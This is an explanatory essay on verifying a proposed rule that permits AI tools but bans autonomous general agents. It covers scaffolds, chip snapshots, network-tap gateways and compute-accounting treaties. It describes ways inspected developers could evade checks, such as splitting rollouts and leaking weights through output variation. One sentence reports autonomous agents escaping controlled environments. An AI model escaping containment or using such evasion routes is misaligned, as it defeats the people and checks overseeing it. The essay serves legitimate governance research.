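# Verifying that AI developers build only tools and not autonomous general agents

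## What a tool-only rule forbids and what would have to be proved

A tool-only rule is a proposed law or treaty that would let developers build AI systems, including very powerful ones, to help people with research, medicine, programming or office work. It would forbid them to build or run autonomous general agents, meaning systems that pursue goals over many steps, across many domains, with little human direction. Advocates call the permitted systems "tool AI". People disagree about whether an outsider could check that a developer or a state follows such a rule, partly because the same trained model can serve as a tool in one product and as an agent in another.

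Verification involves an inspected party, the developer or state whose compliance is in question, and a verifier, which may be a regulator, a rival state or a third body. Arms control verification usually starts with a declaration, in which the inspected party lists what it has and does, and the verifier then tests the list. For AI, the list would cover the models a developer trained, the methods and chips it used, and the work those models now do.

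### Where Aguirre draws the line

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and executive director of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives the fullest account of what a tool-only rule would separate. Aguirre splits "artificial general intelligence" into three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He considers systems with one or two of these properties manageable with effort. He sees the gravest danger in systems that are high in all three, because they could replace people wholesale instead of assisting them. Tool AI is AI that stays outside this overlap. For example, an auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, while AlphaGo is extremely capable but can only play Go.

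An appendix to the essay gives a test for each property, with examples on both sides of the line.

| Property | Strong when | Systems that qualify | Systems that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or someone can easily make it do so | Self-driving vehicles, robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
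| Generality | It has a wide scope, does tasks nobody deliberately trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving vehicles, image generators |
| Intelligence | It matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad range | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

(GPT-4 and o3 are language models from OpenAI; MuZero plays games and AlphaFold predicts protein structures, both from Google DeepMind.)

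The clause about what someone can easily make a system do makes verification harder, because a verifier can't settle the question of autonomy just by watching what the system does. The verifier also has to know what the system would do after a change that nobody has yet made. Aguirre's definition of a "passive" system, which would give its developer lighter liability, raises the same problem because it requires that the system have very little ability to act alone "even under modest modification". He doesn't say how much work counts as modest. It could mean a new instruction, an afternoon of programming or a month of further training, and the classification of many models would depend on the answer. GPT-4 is already an odd case, because hobbyists easily put it into self-running loops in 2023. Its place among the non-autonomous systems presumably reflects how badly it did in those loops.

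Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous, and that pushing hard on any one of these properties tends to raise the others. To get around this, he suggests "myopic" models with a deliberately weakened ability to plan, and pure "oracles" that avoid answering questions about what to do.

Aguirre's definition of tool AI does not exclude every agent, which affects what a verifier would look for. The essay's table of AI types, which also appears on the web in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, lists "competent but narrow and controllable agents" among the examples of tool AI. He would also allow composite systems that are general and capable as a whole but built from several limited parts, provided people can monitor how the parts work together. In such cases he asks for meaningful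 human control, which means people must stay central to the work and keep the key decisions. Where a system acts alone, its developer must offer a guarantee that limits its scope of action, stated as a probability of failure with a reason to believe that number.

*We must not build AI to replace humans*, on the Keep the Future Human campaign's website, says nobody should build systems that combine high levels of all three properties until people can guarantee that the systems are secure. The regulatory tiers in Aguirre's appendix are milder. A developer that wants to train a system strong in all three would need a national authority to approve its safety and security plan in advance, and could deploy the system only with a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. Outright prohibition begins only above computing caps of 10²⁷ operations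 in training or 10²⁰ operations per second in use. A tool-only rule with no licence for systems strong in all three is therefore stricter than Aguirre's scheme below those caps. It also depends more on verification, because counting operations cannot distinguish a tool from an agent of the same size.

### How a model becomes an agent

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers find the weights by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly so that the outputs score better on some measure. The first stage, pre-training, usually takes a great deal of computing work, or compute. In this stage the model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, in an enormous body of text. Aguirre cites an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the training of GPT-4. A model fresh from pre-training can continue almost any text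 but is an unreliable assistant.

Everything after that is post-training. The developer typically trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a scorer grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the higher-graded ones more likely. The scorer can be a person, a second model trained on people's ratings, or a short program, such as one that checks whether a sum is correct.

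In agentic reinforcement learning, the attempt is a sequence of actions. The developer supplies an environment, such as a copy of a shopping website or a folder of faulty code with tests attached. At step *t* the model receives the history so far, *hₜ*, and produces an action *aₜ*. The environment returns an observation *oₜ*, such as an error message or a new web page, and the history grows to include both. After *T* steps the scorer assigns a reward *R*. A recorded attempt is called a rollout. The developer collects many rollouts of the same task, compares their rewards, and adjusts the weights to raise the model's expected reward. When *T* is 1, this is the ordinary training of a question-answering assistant, which suggests that training tools and training agents may have much in common.

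A model's weights do nothing until someone runs them, which is called inference. To get an agent, someone has to run them inside a scaffold, which is conventional software that gives the model a memory, a loop, and tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code. The model outputs a command, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result as the model's next input, and this repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A simple scaffold can be quite short and still change what kind of system a model is. Aguirre's table lists "possibly a tooled and scaffolded O3" under expert-level general AI, which it describes as having "significant but limited autonomy", and does not list o3 without the tools and scaffold.

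Suppose a woman in Lyon has to be in Oslo for a meeting on Thursday morning and has 600 euros to spend. She uses a model as a tool, asking it which routes make sense and which part of the city is close to her meeting. She searches for fares herself, pastes in three of them and asks for a comparison. Then she picks one, pays, and finds a hotel in the same way. The model ran four or five times, each time because she typed something, and she took every action outside the conversation herself.

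Now she opens a different product built on the same model, whose scaffold can use a browser, her calendar and her bank card, and types a single sentence. The model first outputs a search command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the page. The cheap fare sells out while the model is filling in the form, so it chooses an evening flight instead. That flight lands after the hotel's reception has closed, so the model finds another hotel, pays for both and puts the times in her calendar. This might take sixty calls to the model, and she reads only the last output. The two products use the same weights but differ in who acts on the model's outputs and who decides on the next step.

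There are many intermediate cases. The scaffold could wait for her approval before each payment, which would restore human control, but very little of it if she approves without reading. The trip-booking agent is not the kind of system a tool-only rule is meant to prevent, since its task is narrow and the stakes are low, but little in its scaffold is specific to travel. If she can give the same loop any goal, its generality is limited only by the model's competence and the permissions on her accounts. A verifier who saw only that a loop was running would not know whether it was restricted to travel or could be given any goal.

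### Four claims to prove

For an inspected party to show that it keeps a tool-only rule, it would have to establish four things:

1. It trained no autonomous general agent.
2. None of its models has the capability that the rule forbids.
3. It runs no model as an autonomous general agent, either in its products or inside the company.
4. Its declaration leaves nothing out.

Whether training took place between certain dates is a question of fact, and training leaves evidence in the chip-hours used, the data, the environments and the stored rollouts. Inspectors can examine this evidence afterwards if the records survive and are genuine.

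Capability is a property of the model that stays hidden until someone draws it out. Tests can show that a model has a capability but are much worse at showing that it doesn't, because a capable model may still fail if the testers give it a poor scaffold or too little time.

Running a model as an agent is a way of using it, so a developer can start the day after inspectors leave and stop the day before they return. Evidence about use therefore goes out of date in a way that evidence about past training does not. Customers can see at least part of what a public product does, but a developer's use of its own models within the company, known as internal deployment, may leave no trace outside it.

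Claims about acts, properties and uses all depend on the developer's declaration being complete. A developer could prove everything about the data centres it listed and still have another that it did not list. Inspecting the declared sites cannot establish that no others exist.

Claims about training, capability and use each need separate proof. A developer might truthfully report that it never did any agentic reinforcement learning and still own a model general enough to perform well when someone runs it in a loop. Another might have trained an agent and then deleted the weights, so that it no longer has the capability. A capable model can also sit unused on a server, and whether that breaks the rule depends on how the rule is worded. Aguirre's liability proposal covers both the "creation and operation" of dangerous systems. Forbidding only the use would be easier for industry to accept,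 but every developer could then break the rule just by adding a scaffold to a model it already had. Banning the capability would close that gap, but would probably also prohibit some of the best general models on the market.

### Current law and practice

As of late November 2026, no law or treaty appears to impose a tool-only rule. Aguirre complained that the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts systems by risk without treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. The closest proposals in the United States are two bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would halt the training and modification of "advanced" systems, generally those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until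 a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. It would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations.

The permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's bill draws a different line from Aguirre's. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, "can easily be modified" to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a version with a higher threshold, which requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Neither definition mentions autonomy as such. The bill would therefore ban a purely passive oracle of that ability, even though it could pass as a tool under Aguirre's tests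 if it stayed below his compute caps. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) also calls for prohibiting a level of capability.

The bills are unlikely to pass soon. Both went to committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave them little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". In June he signed an executive order that set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* described the process as voluntary.

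Diplomats have made slow progress even on a much narrower class of autonomous system, weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reported that a conference in Geneva had extended its discussions to 2028 without committing to binding rules. One campaigner counted this as the fourteenth year of talks.

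Meanwhile the industry has moved toward autonomy. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, autonomy still lagged behind the other two properties, and the large companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". Leading developers now sell their general models as agents that write and run code, operate a browser or do office tasks, often under the same brand as the chat assistant. By September 2026 a bipartisan group of ten House members was citing incidents in which autonomous agents had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov.

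People can argue over how many of these products have all three of Aguirre's properties at full strength, but a tool-only rule would still have to undo an existing practice, which is harder to police than a ban on something nobody has built yet. On the first day, inspectors would find agent environments, stored rollouts and working scaffolds at every large developer, and their presence alone would not prove cheating. Governments would also have to decide what happens to existing weights. Sanders and Casar would have their new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, and a tool-only rule would need a similar process for models that already work well as agents.

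There are roughly four views on whether anyone could verify all this. Some people think inspectors could do it directly, by examining a developer's models, training data and code. Others think computing power is the only thing a verifier can measure with any confidence. Aguirre leans this way, since his scheme relies on compute accounting and caps. More pessimistic writers argue that nobody can verify a ban that defines the forbidden thing by its purpose, and they cite the Biological Weapons Convention as precedent. A fourth group replies that a verifier need not catch every breach, as long as the risk of early discovery is high enough that cheating isn't worthwhile.

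## The view that inspectors can check models, data and code

The case for direct inspection rests on the fact that everything a developer needs to make an autonomous general agent, from the training environments to the scaffold, exists as files, and that using those files at scale takes thousands of chips. Once legislators specify which files and which uses of chips they forbid, checking a tool-only rule is much like checking a ban on, for instance, training models on the genomes of dangerous viruses. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, say that it is possible to constrain the development of the most advanced AI in ways that independent auditors can check.

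Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most developed version of the case in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND. They argue that a verifier should be able to check any rule about measurable properties of the models, data and code in large-scale AI work. They discuss AI rules in general, and a ban on agents is not among their examples. However, they count as data both what a model trains on and its inputs and outputs once people use it, so their argument would cover a rule against running agents as well as a rule against training them.

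### Chip snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, laid the groundwork for this approach. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) The proposal was based on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, depending on how long they run and how operators arrange them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks which a country is doing. Likewise, the same chips can train a harmless model or a harmful one, and only the code and data differ. Shavit therefore looked for a way to determine afterwards what code and data a chip had processed.

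In Shavit's design, software built into each chip briefly pauses it at random times and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The software then computes a hash of the copy, a short string that anyone with the same data can recompute but that can't be turned back into the data. Inspectors get the hash, while the developer keeps the copy. The developer also keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data and intermediate versions of the weights. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to exactly that fragment of weights. A fragment holds millions of numbers or more, so Shavit considers it plausible that nobody could find a second, innocent transcript that produces the same fragment.

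An inspector can detect a forbidden run by finding evidence of it on a single chip. If the run uses a share *u* of an owner's chips, and each chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average, then after *T* days a chip picked at random holds evidence with probability *q = u(1 − e⁻ᶠᵀ)*. An inspector who examines *s* chips misses the run with probability *(1 − q)ˢ*. For example, if an owner has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a run that does 10²⁵ forbidden operations in 30 days needs about 3,800 of them. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those will hold at least one, so *q* is about 3.6%, and examining a little over 60 chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding the run. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips faster than the H100 worldwide for runs of this size, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

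The number of chip inspections needed rises quickly as training runs get smaller. To catch a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ operations, inspectors would have to make some 24,000 chip inspections a year at the same owner. This matters for a tool-only rule because agentic reinforcement learning starts from an existing model and may use only a small fraction of the compute used to train that model.

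Shavit also lists properties that a verified transcript would reveal, including the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning, which is close to what a tool-only rule would need. But Shavit's design had open problems. Many chips already in use lacked the necessary security hardware, and the software on a chip could not easily distinguish neural network training from climate modelling, so some chips would have to stay exempt.

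### Four subgoals and the weakest link

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals:

- **1A:** The inspected party produced its declared models and outputs in the way it declared.
- **1B:** The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires.
- **2A:** The declared data centres did no large-scale work apart from what the declaration lists.
- **2B:** There are no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips that could do the same job.

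If all four hold, the inspected party cannot have broken the rule on a large scale. Claims about training, capability and use fall under 1A and 1B, and 2A and 2B together establish that the declaration is complete.

A violator needs to defeat only one subgoal and will choose the easiest. Suppose a verifier would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, a declared breach 90% of the time, undeclared work at a known site 80% of the time, and a hidden site 30% of the time. A rational violator would build the hidden site, so the whole system would have a 30% chance of catching a violation. Better checks on declared work would not raise that chance. But Baker and colleagues add that the route that is easiest to hide may cost too much to use, and that a violator may combine several small breaches, each under the threshold for its own subgoal.

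1B may well be the weak point in verifying a tool-only rule. If the rule describes agents badly, a developer can declare its work truthfully, pass every test, and still end up with an autonomous general agent.

### How a check can protect secrets

Developers guard their weights, data and code, and the verifier may work for a rival state. Baker and colleagues therefore want the test to use the full evidence but reveal only a verdict.

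The check could begin with recordings from network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable. Taps between chips would capture the most data, but chipmakers would have to redesign those links because they are proprietary and carry around a terabyte a second. Taps between servers are easier to fit because the links carry about a tenth as much, but they miss data exchanged between chips inside a server. A tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so it would keep only a random sample.

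The developer then declares what the chips were doing. It stores the code, the data and the checkpoints (versions of the weights saved during training), and gives the verifier hashes of them. If the developer later changes a file, its hash will no longer match the one the verifier holds.

Next the verifier picks a few pieces of the declared work at random, such as the training between two neighbouring checkpoints or the answers to several thousand prompts. The developer sends those pieces to a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that the verifier supplies and operates, so the verifier knows that the developer hasn't rigged the test. The developer controls everything that leaves the room and can make sure that only the agreed result gets out, which can be as little as a yes or a no. The cluster repeats the work and compares its results with the declared ones. It can also check them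 against the taps' recordings.

A verifier who repeats a developer's computation may not get exactly the same result, even if the developer is honest. Chips round numbers, and the order in which a chip adds them can change the last digits, so the same model may answer the same prompt slightly differently. For inference, Baker and colleagues list six causes of these differences and a remedy for each, such as recording random seeds, repeating whole batches of prompts together and calculating in whole numbers. For training, the verifier might have to estimate the normal variation statistically and look for differences too large to be noise.

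A match does not prove that the declaration is genuine, because a developer might construct a false one that also reproduces. For example, its "training" code could copy in finished weights hidden in the data, without learning anything. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier accept only code in which every update has the form

*Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)*

where *W* stands for the weights, *gᵢ* is the gradient from the *i*-th batch of data (which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error), and *u* is a short, simple function. Another defence is to have the developer commit to the order of its training data in advance. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes this against forged transcripts, after other researchers had found weaknesses in the original scheme for re-running training.

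Baker and colleagues concede that such defences are rules of thumb and that someone may find a new attack. They also say that confirming from tapped traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program is "an unsolved problem". A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would avoid much of this difficulty, and checking one takes little computation, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the computation needed to produce such proofs as the main obstacle.

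### The gateway design and the first pilots

Tapping every link inside a data centre would take an enormous number of devices. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping only the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. Their gateway hashes all traffic in and out and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter on that fibre gives the developer a copy of the signal, so the developer can confirm that the fibre carries nothing but hashes. The gateway also overwrites spare fields in the data packets and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, because someone could otherwise hide messages in those fields or in the packets' timing.

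Later the verifier asks for the data behind randomly chosen hashes. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the verifier will find at least one false record in *k* requests with probability *1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 requests give the verifier a 96% chance of finding one, however much traffic the data centre handles.

The gateway serves 1A and 2A. It cannot stop a developer from doing undeclared work inside the building, but it makes the results harder to get out. The largest remaining gap is that the model's answers vary slightly even when nobody is cheating, so a cheat could encode a message by choosing among the acceptable variants. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.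 They point to recent progress in making inference exactly repeatable, which would reduce this capacity, but they have not built the device and write that "empirical validation of the setup is still required".

Under a tool-only rule, the gateway would presumably record an agent that browses the web or sends email, but an agent that spends a month working on the company's own research code, using only tools in the same building, would send very little through it.

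Two companies have begun to build equipment of this kind. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, dates from after 28 July 2026 and describes both projects. Amodo is building a system that taps a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes their work, using a method called DiFR that tolerates small numerical differences. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers that a government-funded red team attacks. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including the failures.

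Amodo gives no results from either project. Its account is good evidence that engineers can now assemble the parts, but it doesn't show how well the parts would resist someone determined to cheat. Amodo says such systems might verify, for example, that certain chips do only inference, that the model in use is one that passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. A tool-only rule would depend most on the last of these.

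### A tool-only rule written for inspectors

Suppose legislators write the rule in two clauses. The training clause bars developers from changing a model's weights using a reward for an attempt in which the model took more than one action and saw the result of one before choosing the next. The use clause bars anyone from passing a model's output through a tool and back to the model more than five times without a new message from a person. Neither clause mentions autonomy or purpose, and a program could check both by counting.

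For 1A, the developer declares its training runs and the verifier re-runs a sample. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model generates much of its training data during training, so nobody can fix a random order for the data beforehand. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest checking that the developer did not generate the data in a way that would help it forge a record. The difficulty would remain under the training clause, since developers could still use reinforcement learning on single answers. In multi-step work, a website may also no longer return the page it returned during the original attempt, so the verifier would have to treat the recorded page as data and find another way to establish that it was real.

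For 1B, the trusted cluster counts the actions in each rewarded attempt. This works if the developer stores each attempt whole. But a developer could split a fifty-step rollout into fifty exercises, each of which shows the model the history so far and rewards only the next action. The cluster would then count one action per exercise. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could show where a random sample of their data came from, which might expose the splitting. Legislators could also forbid any exercise whose prompt contains the results of earlier actions, but that would rule out training some ordinary tools, such as a model that helps a programmer who pastes in an error message.

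Inspectors need stored prompts and outputs to check the use clause. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them costs about 0.01% as much as running the model, so the objection would be privacy rather than expense. Some companies now promise customers not to keep such records.

For 2A and 2B, the verifier has to account for the work of the known chips and look for unknown ones, just as it would if the rule didn't concern agents. The size of the violation does matter, because Baker and colleagues cover only work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months. By Shavit's figures, 2,000 H100s running for two months at full theoretical speed perform about 10²⁵ operations, half the estimate that Aguirre cites for all of GPT-4's training. A developer could probably turn an existing model into a better agent with much less computation.

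Baker and colleagues expect their scheme to cover a rule that applies to 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one that applies to all of it, because a breach confined to a small part of the data might need little compute. The training clause applies to all of the data. If multi-step attempts made up 3% of a declared run, random checks might find some of them, but wouldn't be guaranteed to. Breaches in use could also be missed, because a single agent running on a few dozen chips falls far below the threshold.

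Baker and colleagues describe how to write rules that achieve their aim as an important unsolved problem. Where legislators cannot target the danger precisely, they suggest conservative limits, to be revised as understanding improves. For a tool-only rule, this would mean forbidding some harmless training so that inspectors have a line they can check. That seems to me the best reply available to supporters of this view, but whether the restriction is acceptable depends on how much ordinary tool training it would forbid.

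### Which layers could start now

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to collect evidence, which they call layers. Each layer could in principle serve all four subgoals, so a violator who got past one would still face the others. If two independent layers each missed a violation half the time, both would miss it a quarter of the time.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Early versions exist, but secure ones may require new chips |
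| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips for comparison with the declaration | Some taps would fit existing equipment, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard chips worked, and re-running shows what the declared work required | Sensors would fit existing chips, but the methods need research and trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches to the verifier | Could start with little preparation |
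| Interviews | The verifier questions staff | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | States gather evidence with or without consent | Already an established practice |

The chip-based layer would give the most precise evidence but probably take the longest. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers on small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and that makers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Some of the technology is already useful where the parties trust each other more. The UK's AI Security Institute took a small step towards 1B by using it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing confidential material.

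A verifier could use taps and sensors without replacing the chips, but it would have to install a great many, possibly one for every chip if it wanted small margins of error. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent all the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they recommend pilots and hostile testing before mass production. The Amodo and Lucid projects are at that early stage.

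A government that adopted a tool-only rule now could therefore begin with declarations, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, and ask developers to preserve their training records for later checks. Adding more layers of verification would not fix a badly drafted rule, because taps, sensors and chips would all test for the same wrong thing. Staff are a partial exception, because an engineer who spent six months building practice environments for agents knows what they were for, even if the stored files contain only single-action exercises.

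## The view that only computing power can be verified

Even a rule that inspectors can check by counting actions requires access to a developer's files, and the developer can make the count appear compliant by splitting up its rollouts. Some researchers would therefore have the verifier measure the amount of computing that goes into a model, as a cruder proxy for the danger.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They focus on checking whether anyone is carrying out a pre-training run above an agreed size. They would prefer inspectors to know that a data centre does nothing dangerous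 in pre-training, post-training or inference, but they set this goal aside because nobody can yet define dangerous development well enough to check for it. They consider size a rough proxy for danger at present but doubt that it will stay good enough, since they expect much of the danger to come from post-training and from running existing models.

Scher and Thiergart's report contains most of what someone would need to defend the view that only compute can be verified. They don't make that claim themselves, and they also discuss capability tests, interviews and whistleblowers.

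### A total and an absence

To show that a site has no autonomous general agent, the inspected party has to show that no combination of model, scaffold and use there is one. A single exception makes the claim false, and an inspector who has examined 99% of the combinations may still have missed an exception. The number of combinations also keeps growing, because an engineer can write a new scaffold in an afternoon.

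A verifier can check a limit on computing without knowing what all of the computing was used for. If the chips at a site could perform at most *T* operations in a month, and the verifier has confirmed that *V* of them were used for permitted work, then everything else done there used at most *T − V* operations, even if it involved a method that no inspector has heard of.

Treaties have often used numerical limits for a similar reason. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that such limits avoid disputes over how to interpret words. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap hindered work on larger warheads, and neither side had to prove what a test was for.

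### Why chips are easier to count than programs

The bound *T − V* holds only if the list of chips used to calculate *T* is complete, and the verifier still has to show that it is. This is easier for chips than for software, which anyone can copy in seconds. Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. ASML alone builds the machines that etch the most advanced ones, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90% of the most advanced AI processors. Two or three companies dominate the special memory they use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors could register new chips there and follow them to their data centres. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret buildings, because the world has tens of thousands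 of data centres and probably only a small fraction contain AI chips.

Large collections of working chips are also conspicuous because they need a lot of electricity and cooling. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Chips that have already been sold are the other weak point. Companies had bought millions of them before anyone proposed a register, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they went.

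Aguirre would first have developers report total computation to a regulator for any model above 10²⁵ operations in training or 10¹⁸ operations per second in use. Developers would start with good-faith quarterly estimates and later attach a cryptographically certified figure to each output. To stop developers from resetting the total, a fine-tuned model's count includes the operations that went into its base model, and the count for a small model trained on a larger model's outputs includes the larger model's operations.

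### Compute accounting

Scher and Thiergart's method for known chips is compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as many entries as possible, and the operator then argues that the remaining unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation. The verifier can confirm an entry by re-running a sample of the declared work, as Shavit proposed. Alternatively, the operator can show that certain chips could not have taken part in a large training run, because they had no power or their connections were too slow.

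The following illustration uses invented figures. A data centre has 10,000 chips and runs them for 30 days, which gives

*10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million chip-hours.*

The verifier confirms that 6.9 million went on permitted work, so 0.3 million remain unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of an H100's top speed, the unexplained hours amount to

*300,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations.*

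If the law forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations, this site passes easily, because even a secret run that used every unexplained hour would reach only about 4% of the limit. But the verifier has to keep a running total of the unexplained hours, because an operator with the same gap every month could accumulate 10²⁵ operations in just under two years, and an owner with 24 such sites could do it in a month.

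The declared work can also hide spare capacity. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations may honestly have performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier allows for this, a dishonest operator can claim the repetition, skip it, and use the spare chip time for other work. In the worst case for the site above, all 6.9 million chip-hours were attributed to a training run with that allowance. Without the repetition, the run would have taken two-thirds of the time, leaving 2.3 million chip-hours, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, for other work. That is nearly eight times the remainder in the accounts. The verifier therefore has to establish how much chip time the declared work needed, as well as whether it can be reproduced.

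Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent that would spend billions of dollars on deception. They think that verifying even a limit on known chips "appears difficult" against such an opponent. A cluster that both governments trust would be hard to build, and many of the other methods may fail against determined deception.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, turned this approach into a full draft treaty. It targets superintelligence and would not restrict many weaker agents, but it shows what a verifier would have to do if states relied mainly on compute. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computing power as "an available proxy". They also remove the need to prove intent, because under their definitions unauthorised development that exceeds the limits "shall be assumed to have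 the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

The draft has a separate limit for post-training, which covers any further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the general limit of 10²⁴ operations, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using those weights but can stop large modifications. The table gives each limit in chip-hours, at the speed assumed in the illustration.

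| Limit in the draft treaty | What happens above it | Chip-hours needed to reach it | Share of the example site's month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations, any training run | Banned | 690,000 | 9.6% |
| 10²³ operations, post-training | Banned | 69,000 | 1% |
| 10²² operations, any training run | Requires approval and monitoring | 6,900 | 0.1% |

The example site, with 4% of its hours unexplained, could show that it stayed under the general limit but not the post-training limit, which would require it to account for 99% of its hours. This is a serious difficulty for a tool-only rule, because the smaller limits, which require the most exact accounting, are also the most likely to catch someone turning an existing model into an agent.

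The treaty would also require states to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and to switch off chips if inspectors can't establish what they are used for. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, which the owner wouldn't have to declare, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate, they would reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks.

### What the unexplained hours could buy

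Whether 4 × 10²³ operations are enough to make an agent depends on how many operations reinforcement learning takes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divides these into generating the rollouts, scoring them with a reference copy of the model, and updating the weights. For a model with *N* parameters (individual weights), generating a token takes roughly *2N* operations and training on it takes *6N*. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the sum, *8N* per token. Scoring with a reference copy would add another *2N*.

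At *8N*, the unexplained hours would cover 500 billion tokens of rollouts from a model with 100 billion parameters. That is 10 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each, which seems like more than enough to teach a model to work in a loop.

Published totals for whole runs are less informative. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives figures between about 6.7 × 10¹⁹ and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ operations for training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The example site could repeat the larger run more than 4,500 times, but a small mathematics model is a poor guide to the computation needed to train a capable general agent.

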